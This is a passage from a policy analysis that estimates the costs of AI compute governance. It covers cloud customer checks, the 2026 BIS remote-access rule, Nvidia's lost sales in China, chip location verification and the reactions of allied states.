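ITIF worries more about delay and lost customers than about the price of a check. Few countries have electronic identity cards that a provider can verify automatically, so its staff would have to examine documents from around the world, in many languages. Someone who expects a server within minutes might go to a European or Asian competitor. That is a loss for the United States, but globally it is mostly a transfer between providers, except where the customer gets a worse service or gives up.

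### Whom to check

Suppose cloud providers open 100,000 new accounts a year. They could check every new customer, or only the 500 who rent enough computing power to train a very large model.

| Customers checked | Number of checks | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new account, at Commerce's rate | 100,000 | $39 | $3.9 million |
| Every new account, at the lowest bank rate | 100,000 | $500 | $50 million |
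| Every new account, at the highest bank rate | 100,000 | $4,500 | $450 million |
| Very large customers only, at the highest bank rate | 500 | $4,500 | $2.25 million |

The choice of which customers to check affects the total cost much more than the price of each check, which Commerce and the Coalition dispute. Checking 500 customers as thoroughly as the most expensive bank does would cost less than giving every customer a 20-minute check. Even if each of the 500 reviews cost ten times the highest bank rate, the total would be $22.5 million, less than half the cost of checking everyone at the lowest rate.

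A narrow scheme also puts the cost on people who can easily bear it. The 2024 proposal covered free trials, which earn the provider nothing, and a customer paying $5 a month would take almost eight months to bring in $39. Renting 750 Nvidia H100 chips at, say, $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year, so a $4,500 review would add about 0.03 per cent to the bill.

A narrow scheme would also require fewer firms to have a programme. A web host without AI chips, for example, could ignore the scheme. This would reduce the total cost, because much of the cost in Commerce's tables comes from writing, updating and certifying programmes, which a firm must do however many customers it has to check.

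Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme of this kind in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power high enough not to affect ordinary developers, and to adjust it as technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They also saw this as more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't easily take back a chip.

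Their approach avoids part of the Coalition's objection about visibility. A provider knows how many chips a customer is renting and for how long, because it bills for them, though it may not know what the customer is running.

People can evade a threshold by staying below it. ITIF makes this point about the AI reports in the 2024 proposal, and it applies here too. A customer could divide a training run between several providers, or rent through several shell companies. Catching this would require providers to compare records, which would cost more and reveal more about their customers. A narrow scheme would also do nothing about hackers who need only one cheap server, the problem the 2021 order was meant to solve, and this smaller scope is part of why it would cost less.

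### The remote-access rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 also has a high threshold. BIS states it in total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips in a data centre or in several linked ones (National Law Review, 2026). An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes about 750 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips that came later. A cluster of 750 H100s draws about one megawatt.

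A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than this amount to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of such countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran. In export law, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions.

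In practice, the supplier has to find out about its customer's customers. BIS expects it to get and keep records of the foreign data centre's checks, including whether any company renting there has Chinese or other restricted owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must tell the buyer that one will be required if the chips' use later changes.

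This last duty makes the cost ongoing. A data centre in Norway might buy chips for European customers without needing a licence, then sign a contract with a Chinese company two years later. It would then need permission from BIS for chips already in its racks. Data centres that were serving restricted companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

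Providers may have to run many checks even though the threshold keeps the number of sensitive customers small. The rule covers access through intermediaries, so a large data centre may have to ask a small reseller who its customers are. The ownership question is also broader than in the 2024 proposal, which was concerned with people who controlled a company or owned at least 25 per cent of it. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney advise data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from a restricted country. A Chinese fund with a 2 per cent stake wouldn't make a company Chinese for licensing purposes, but someone would have to spend time establishing that.

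Jones Day also notes that the rule requires a licence when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. A data centre would need to know something about its customers' business as well as who owns them. The rule has an exclusion for recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, but a company that relies on it has to file a notice with BIS.

Suppliers must also report some shipments monthly. BIS now requires licenses for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia, but exempts shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, which may give those companies an advantage there. In return, the supplier must report each exempt shipment by the first business day of the following month. Most of the required information, such as the product, quantity and date, is already on the invoice, but the supplier may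 need longer to identify the ultimate parents of everyone involved and any additional end users.

Suppliers must also pay for legal advice on a new rule. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it departs from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) 2009 position on rented computing power. WilmerHale points out that the rule never defines "remote access". BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

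In 2024 companies had three months to dispute the government's figures before anything took effect. This time BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, so most of the industry's claims about cost are probably still to come.

The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate in the meantime. If the rule affects 300 foreign data-centre operators, and each reviews 20 customers a year at the highest bank rate, the 6,000 reviews would cost $27 million. Maintaining the programmes would add $16 million at Commerce's high rate of about $54,500 per firm, which excludes the checks. If 100 suppliers each spend one working day a month on the new reports, that adds another $1 million, for a total of about $45 million a year. The numbers of firms and customers are invented, but tripling all of them would raise the annual bill to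 no more than hundreds of millions.

Not all of that cost is additional. Suppliers already had to avoid selling chips to Chinese companies abroad, so they were asking who owned the buyer. The extra work is mostly checking the buyers' own customers, and foreign data centres will do much of it. An estimate for the United States alone would therefore be lower, except where data centres pass the cost back by paying less for American chips.

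If a tenth of the rule's cost belongs to AI safety, the premium from these checks is about $4.5 million a year. The AI share of the 2024 proposal's cost would also have been small, because the identity checks came from an order about hacking. The cost line that includes the AI reports is at most $15 million of the $172 million, and part of that is paperwork from resellers.

However, the remote-access rule probably costs more in lost business than in paperwork. BIS decides licence applications case by case. A data centre that doesn't get a licence has to keep its restricted customers below the threshold or turn them away, and may then need fewer American chips.

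## How much do chipmakers lose in sales?

When an export rule blocks a sale, the chipmaker usually loses less than the revenue from that sale, because it may avoid the cost of making the chip or find another buyer.

The clearest case began in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip, designed mainly for Chinese customers, in China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8.0 billion of sales in the next quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supplier orders it no longer needed, $1 billion less than the estimate Fortune (2025) had reported in April.

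Nvidia's loss was the charge plus the gross profit (revenue minus production costs) it would have made on the $10.5 billion of lost sales. Adding the charge to the full $10.5 billion would overstate the loss, because the price of a chip already includes the cost of making it. Without the charge, Nvidia's gross margin that quarter would have been 71.3 per cent. If the H20 earned that margin, the lost gross profit was $7.5 billion, and the total loss was $12 billion rather than $15 billion. Nvidia recovered $180 million of this by selling some of the H20s outside China, according to Fortune (2025).

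The same rule stopped AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, from selling its MI308 chip in China. AMD warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million and later estimated that it would lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025.

In August 2025 the government granted licences for some H20 sales. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20 chips in a quarter if the political obstacles went away. It sold about $60 million worth, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

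### What Nvidia earns from China

Nvidia's accounts also give its total revenue from China, including Hong Kong. These figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

| Year ending in January | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

The fall of $5.4 billion in the last year is only about half of the H20 sales that Nvidia said it had lost in two quarters. One reason is that the table groups sales by where customers are headquartered. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia used to group them by where it shipped the chips. Sales to a Chinese firm that builds servers for customers elsewhere now count under China, and sales to a Taiwanese firm that builds them for Chinese customers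 count under Taiwan.

The table is a poor guide to what the controls cost. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue from China by this measure almost doubled from a year earlier, to $7.9 billion, yet the licensed data-centre chips Nvidia shipped to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, according to Nvidia. The table also has no year from before the controls, which began in October 2022.

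### The licences of 2026

On 15 January 2026, BIS began deciding case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the Federal Register (2026). Until then, its default had been to refuse. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best chips.

The conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The chips have to enter the United States for testing, so they also incur a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia has been unable to pass on to its customers.

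BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would add 28 hours of paperwork in total. That estimate almost certainly doesn't include the work of showing that no factory capacity has been diverted. Even so, the paperwork costs very little compared with the value of the sales.

Few chips reached China, and this time the main obstacle was Beijing. Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. In August China began approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its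 financial year.

Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, not just the H200.

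About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, far below what an H200 sells for. Either most of them aren't in Nvidia's sales figure for that quarter or the count is wrong.

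If the US allows a chip sale and China blocks it, the lost revenue is at most an indirect cost of American policy. It could be one if China blocks American chips because it no longer trusts the US to keep supplying them.

### Would someone else have bought the chips?

The main dispute is about what happens to a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China. If chips are scarce, another customer buys it and Nvidia loses only the difference in profit. If Nvidia can make as many as it likes, it could have served both customers, so it loses the whole profit on the Chinese sale.

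Let $R$ be the value of the refused sales, $m$ the gross margin on them, $f$ the fraction that other customers replace, and $d$ the amount by which the margin on the replacement sales is lower. The lost profit is

$$L = R\,[\,m(1-f) + f d\,]$$

Nvidia estimated its lost H20 sales for one quarter at $8.0 billion. If supply is ample, no other customers replace the Chinese sales ($f$ = 0), and Nvidia loses its 71.3 per cent margin on them, or $5.7 billion. If supply is scarce, other customers replace all of them ($f$ = 1). Nvidia then loses $0.4 billion if the margin on the replacement sales is 5 percentage points lower, and nothing if it is the same. It could even gain, because the H20 was a weakened chip and the same factory capacity might have earned more from a better one.

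The ample-supply case better fits the spring of 2025. Nvidia expected revenue of $45.0 billion for the next quarter and treated the whole $8.0 billion as lost. Its revenue came to $46.7 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so other customers replaced at most about $1.7 billion of the lost sales, and perhaps none. Nvidia had built the H20 for one market, and production can take more than a year to arrange, so it couldn't quickly switch to making other chips.

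The case that supply was scarce looks much stronger by 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They reached $279 billion in July, when the company reported "certain supply constraints", and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

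Nvidia's sales also kept beating forecasts that excluded China. In August 2026 Nvidia predicted revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. It then reported $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China. Without those licensed sales, revenue was still $5.4 billion above the forecast. Nvidia expects $130 billion for the following quarter, again assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

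Growth alone doesn't prove that other customers bought the chips China would have bought, since Nvidia might have grown even faster with sales to China. After the H20 rule, an automatic adjustment cut the top revenue goal for Nvidia's executive pay from $190 billion to $160 billion for the year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag. Nvidia's revenue that year was $215.9 billion, well above even the original goal. Demand elsewhere was clearly stronger than planned, but some of it would have existed without the rule.

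There is also some evidence that chips are not scarce. In its July accounts, Nvidia describes customers who want chips but lack the power, buildings or credit to use them. It has taken on some risk to help them. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on data centres that OpenAI will rent in Ohio, and it has promised to rent computing power from some cloud companies if nobody else will. It wouldn't need to do this if it had a long queue of customers ready to pay. Chinese companies with their own buildings and power could have bought chips without such help, so replacing those customers may cost Nvidia more than the margins suggest.

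If an H200 exporter truthfully certifies that a chip wasn't needed to fill an American order, refusing its sale to China doesn't free it for an American customer. Someone in a third country might still buy it. Still, it is fairest to assume that licensed H200s are in ample supply, even while Nvidia's newest chips are scarce.

There is now the same disagreement about the remote-access rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If supply were ample, that would reduce Nvidia's gross profit by $33 billion to $46 billion at its current gross margin of about 75 per cent. Kress said the rule would have no effect on revenue, because so many customers were waiting for Nvidia's newest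 chips.

Nvidia has had reasons both to overstate and to understate its losses. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called China a $50 billion opportunity while he was lobbying for permission to sell there. Kress was reassuring investors the day after a rule that Nvidia couldn't change. The supply figures are better evidence than either statement, and they support Kress's view for the next year or so. But Nvidia is spending heavily to end the shortage, and once supply catches up with demand, each refused sale will cost it nearly all the profit it would have made on that sale.

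### Research spending

Chipmakers' most common argument about the long run is that sales pay for research, so American companies that lose the Chinese market will eventually fall behind. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which its members fund, told BIS that American chip companies earn about 70 per cent of their revenue abroad and spend about 20 per cent of revenue on research. If research stayed at 20 per cent of revenue, losing $8.0 billion of sales would cut research spending by $1.6 billion.

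That would be an overestimate for Nvidia, even if the estimate's assumptions are right. Nvidia spent 9.2 per cent of its revenue on research in the quarter to July 2025, which would make the cut about $0.7 billion. But there is no sign of a cut. A year later, its research spending had risen by 64 per cent, to $7.1 billion a quarter. In the same quarter it paid shareholders $25.7 billion through dividends and share buybacks, more than three times what it spent on research, so it isn't short of research money. It might still choose to invest less in products for China.

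Smaller suppliers may be more vulnerable. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study by Crosignani and co-authors, compared American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what overall market movements would imply, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell too. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that weren't under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

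Federal Reserve employees co-wrote the study, and the Fed has less of a stake in the answer than the chipmakers do. The finding about lost customers is evidence against the scarce-supply case, but it describes companies across many industries rather than a chipmaker with customers waiting. The $130 billion is a one-off fall in value that reflects years of expected profits, so it can't be compared directly with one year's lost sales. Most of it has nothing to do with AI, because the study covers controls on many kinds of Chinese customers.

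### Chinese substitutes

A rule that keeps Nvidia out of China also protects Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition. A Chinese company that can't rely on American chips has to adapt its software to local ones, and once it has done so, it has less reason to switch back.

Events since 2025 are consistent with this. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed some in August and approved H200 sales in December. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that American supply might stop again at any time. By August 2026, James was reporting that it was too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. The Semiconductor Industry Association says export rules have pushed customers around the world towards non-American suppliers, but it doesn't say how many have switched.

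But China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted sales of AI chips in 2022. In 2015 its government published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan that aimed to replace imported technology, and in 2018 Huawei announced its Ascend 910 AI chip. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China in 2026, Beijing limited imports even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, so getting the best available chips was not its only aim.

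The controls probably sped up a change that was already happening, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Beijing's refusal of the H200 doesn't settle the question, because it could reflect either a long-standing policy or a response to the earlier bans. American limits on chipmaking equipment make the effect even harder to estimate, because they make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to meet the demand that the chip controls redirect to them.

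The cost to Nvidia depends on how much sooner it loses the Chinese market. In 2025, it lost H20 sales at a rate of $8.0 billion a quarter, equivalent to $32 billion a year. At that rate, each year sooner costs Nvidia up to $22.8 billion in gross profit. The global cost is lower because Chinese chipmakers gain part of what Nvidia loses.

### The share that belongs to safety

This estimate attributes a tenth of the cost of these controls to AI safety, because Washington's main reason for them is rivalry with China. The table applies that share to refused sales of $32 billion a year and assumes that Nvidia's margin is 5 percentage points lower when it sells to other buyers.

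| Share of refused sales that other customers replace | Nvidia's lost gross profit ($ billion a year) | Part put down to safety ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| All | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The figures in the middle column attribute the full cost to safety as a stress test. The $32 billion is a guess that assumes 2025's pace would have continued, though the $30 billion cut in the executives' revenue goal suggests a loss of about the same size.

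For 2026, the bottom two rows are more realistic than the first. If Beijing would have blocked half of the sales anyway, the safety premium is roughly $100 million to $300 million a year. The charges on unsold chips, $4.5 billion at Nvidia and up to $0.8 billion at AMD, would add about $0.5 billion to that premium, but only once. Even $100 million a year is more than 20 times the $4.5 million estimated for customer checks under the remote-access rule.

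Adding Jefferies' forecast to these figures would overstate the loss, because Nvidia wouldn't have made both sets of sales in full if neither rule existed. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may rent them abroad, and one that could buy them freely would rent fewer. Based on the forecast alone, the lost sales attributable to safety would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year if supply were ample, and almost nothing while other customers are waiting for chips.

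## What does it cost to track chips after they are sold?

Export licences and customer checks apply before a chip leaves the seller, but smugglers can move it afterwards. In March 2026 American prosecutors described a scheme in which an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers. About $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Location verification would make such diversions harder to hide. The technology is cheap, and the larger cost, if there is one, comes from foreign buyers who don't want American tracking in their data centres.

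### How to find a chip

The most direct method is to inspect the chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection would work. The data centre hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then visit and compare a random sample of chips with the list. They also need to check that the machines work. In the March 2026 case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers with serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Video tours take less time but are easier to fake. An auditor could also ask a customer to send back particular chips at short notice.

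A sworn declaration costs far less, because the company only has to keep records and sign a statement that its chips are where they should be. But a smuggler can sign a false statement. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to a similar method, checking export documents, because people can forge them.

The remaining method uses timed signals. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time $t$ between message and reply limits the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip:

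$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow network can also delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be, making it look as if it might be far away, so landmarks have to be near the main data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls.

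The chipmaker has to supply the software, someone has to run the landmarks, and the customer has to install the software and keep the chips connected. Signals can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. This is a serious gap because smugglers usually divert chips in transit. Officials would need a list of the chips that should have reported to notice that one never had. Someone with physical access might also extract a chip's secret key and use it on a computer in an approved country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities instead, but they have tested this only on a small scale.

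### What the methods cost

A cost-benefit analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that timed signals were more cost-effective than physical inspections, and concluded that the most effective system would probably combine signals with a small number of inspections. Infobae, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, dates the finding to September 2026 and describes signals as the cheapest option. The ranking alone doesn't show how much signals would cost.

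Most of the available cost estimates come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, which wants stronger export enforcement. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each. The two estimates must be for different systems, because even 100 such servers would cost $1 million in about five months. The larger estimate is safer to use for a worldwide network, though it may be too high, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips worked with servers from Google's ordinary cloud service.

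The government would also need staff. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the Chip Security Act to give BIS enough extra work for 10 full-time employees, who would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. The work would include writing the regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress.

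Inspections cost more than signals, but little compared with what a site earns. Two inspectors on that average pay who spent a week on one site would cost about $15,000, including $6,000 for travel. A site that rents out 750 H100s might earn $13 million a year, so a yearly inspection would cost about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Finding enough inspectors would be harder than paying for them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest letting private auditors do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

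### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling the mechanisms it requires "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats that phrase in arguing against the bill. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could implement the mechanisms, but had never put that in writing. According to Infobae, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this.

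Both sides have an interest in the answer, so Nvidia's existing software is better evidence than their claims. By December 2025, three months before the Association's statement, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, TRT World reported. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). So it is clearly feasible to locate chips whose owners cooperate, but it is fair to call the technology "untested" for catching owners who don't.

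The cost also depends on what the law requires. The bill originally set a deadline of 180 days after enactment, but a major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years, so a mandate for new hardware might well have been infeasible. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, a software update might be enough. IAPS thinks such an update could take as little as six months.

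The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. By early November the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, The Korea Times reported. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final text of the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Eastland reported this the next day.

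The bill would let the Commerce Department choose between location tracking and "inventory monitoring", so it could require little more than good records. An amendment drafted in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the department analyse the costs of the possible mechanisms and recommend a cost-effective set.

### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia began imposing some of this tracking itself while Congress was still negotiating. Customers install its program, Fleet Intelligence, on their servers to watch for faults, overheating and idle chips. Nvidia (2026) made the program generally available in May and published its code so that outsiders could check it. Exame reports that the service is free to companies that own or rent data-centre chips. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred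 access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, for use in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, it created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board. A new vice president will assess national security risks with a specialist team, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

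This suggests the marginal cost of the software is close to zero. Nvidia had already written it to help customers run their data centres, and it gives it away. Checking one more chip takes a few more messages. Most of the new costs are for staff to visit sites, investigate chips that stop reporting and deal with BIS.

But Nvidia may have acted to placate Congress rather than because tracking is cheap. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how the location audits would work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, which leaves out the H100 and H200. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, worth about $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. That is less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter.

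The table shows the estimated yearly cost of a system that relies on signals and uses some inspections. Only the first two rows are based on published estimates.

| Item | Assumption | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 | 2.5 to 12.5 |
| BIS staff | 10 people at $240,000 | 2.4 |
| Customers' time | 1,000 companies, 40 hours each at $118 an hour | 4.7 |
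| Inspections | 200 visits at $15,000 | 3.0 |
| Chipmakers' compliance staff | 50 people at $240,000 | 12.0 |
| Total | | 24.6 to 34.6 |

If AI safety accounts for a tenth of this total, the premium is about $2.5 million to $3.5 million a year. Even if the last three items cost five times as much, the total would be around $110 million and the safety share around $11 million. Some of the compliance staff would have been needed anyway to enforce the existing export rules.

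### Backdoors

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. They cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). They also mentioned calls in Congress for mandatory tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches.

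Tracking a chip doesn't require the power to disable it. The bill states that it must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can't turn chips off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry about future controls. Foster's original plan, which Reuters reported in 2025, would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose a law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before it connects. American officials have secretly put trackers in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export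 Control* (2025).

Hackers could also exploit the tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips, though security specialists cited by TRT World think the checks can be made safe. The risk depends on the design. A timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is but needn't expose the data it is processing. A monitoring program on every server is a bigger target, because a hacker who corrupted an update might get into many data centres at once. Publishing the code reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The bill tells the commerce secretary to make sure that location checks are safe, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that an earlier draft of the bill didn't say what would happen if users faked their signals. Faked signals would defeat the tracking but wouldn't necessarily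 endanger anyone's data. A successful attack through the tracking software could easily cost more than everything in the table, but there is no good basis for estimating how likely one is.

### Has suspicion cost any sales?

The best evidence on the cost comes from China. After Washington began licensing the H20 in August 2025, Nvidia sold only a tiny fraction of the $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter it had thought possible. Chinese regulators had questioned the company shortly before. If suspicion of tracking caused even a tenth of the shortfall, Nvidia lost roughly $200 million to $500 million in sales in one quarter, while the tracking bill was still only a proposal.

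The push to track chips may have caused none of these lost sales. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and a warning about backdoors would have been a convenient way to encourage them. The estimate of sales lost to export licensing already includes most of these sales, so adding them here would count them twice.

For the rest of the world, the evidence is mainly an analogy with satellites. A former congressman writes in Townhall that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. This shows that buyers will pay to avoid American regulation when they have an alternative. But those buyers were avoiding export licences, which are more of a nuisance than a location check that runs in the background.

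Nvidia's customers currently have few good alternatives, and many are waiting for its newest chips, so they may accept tracking now and object once chips are easier to get. If tracking eventually cost Nvidia 0.1% of its sales at the latest quarter's rate, the company would lose about $460 million of revenue and $350 million of gross profit a year, ten times the highest total in the table. Some of that would go to Huawei or another competitor, so the global loss would be smaller.

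## How have partner states and Gulf investors responded to limits on chip access?

American chip rules also affect friendly countries. Since 2023 the United States has limited, or tried to limit, what the Gulf monarchies, much of Europe and most recently Singapore can buy. It mainly fears that the chips will end up in China or that Chinese companies will rent them from abroad. A partner that resents these limits might cooperate less on other matters or look for chips elsewhere. That would add to the cost of compute governance, though it is much harder to estimate in dollars than a lost sale.

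### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Notes from Poland (2025), eighteen close allies faced no new restrictions. Countries such as China and Russia, which already couldn't buy advanced chips, faced tighter restrictions. Almost all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Portugal and Israel, were in a middle tier and could each import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

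A middle-tier country could double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. Companies that the US government trusted could also apply to import up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap.

Poland learned of the cap days after its digital affairs minister had said he wanted the country to become a European leader in AI. His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, called the cap a long-term problem, and the Polish embassy in Washington asked for an explanation. But Standerski also said that Poland was using less than 10 per cent of its new allowance, or fewer than 5,000 chips, and that the cap wouldn't halt Polish AI in 2025 or 2026. The government had recently announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, enough to buy about 8,000 chips at $30,000 each.

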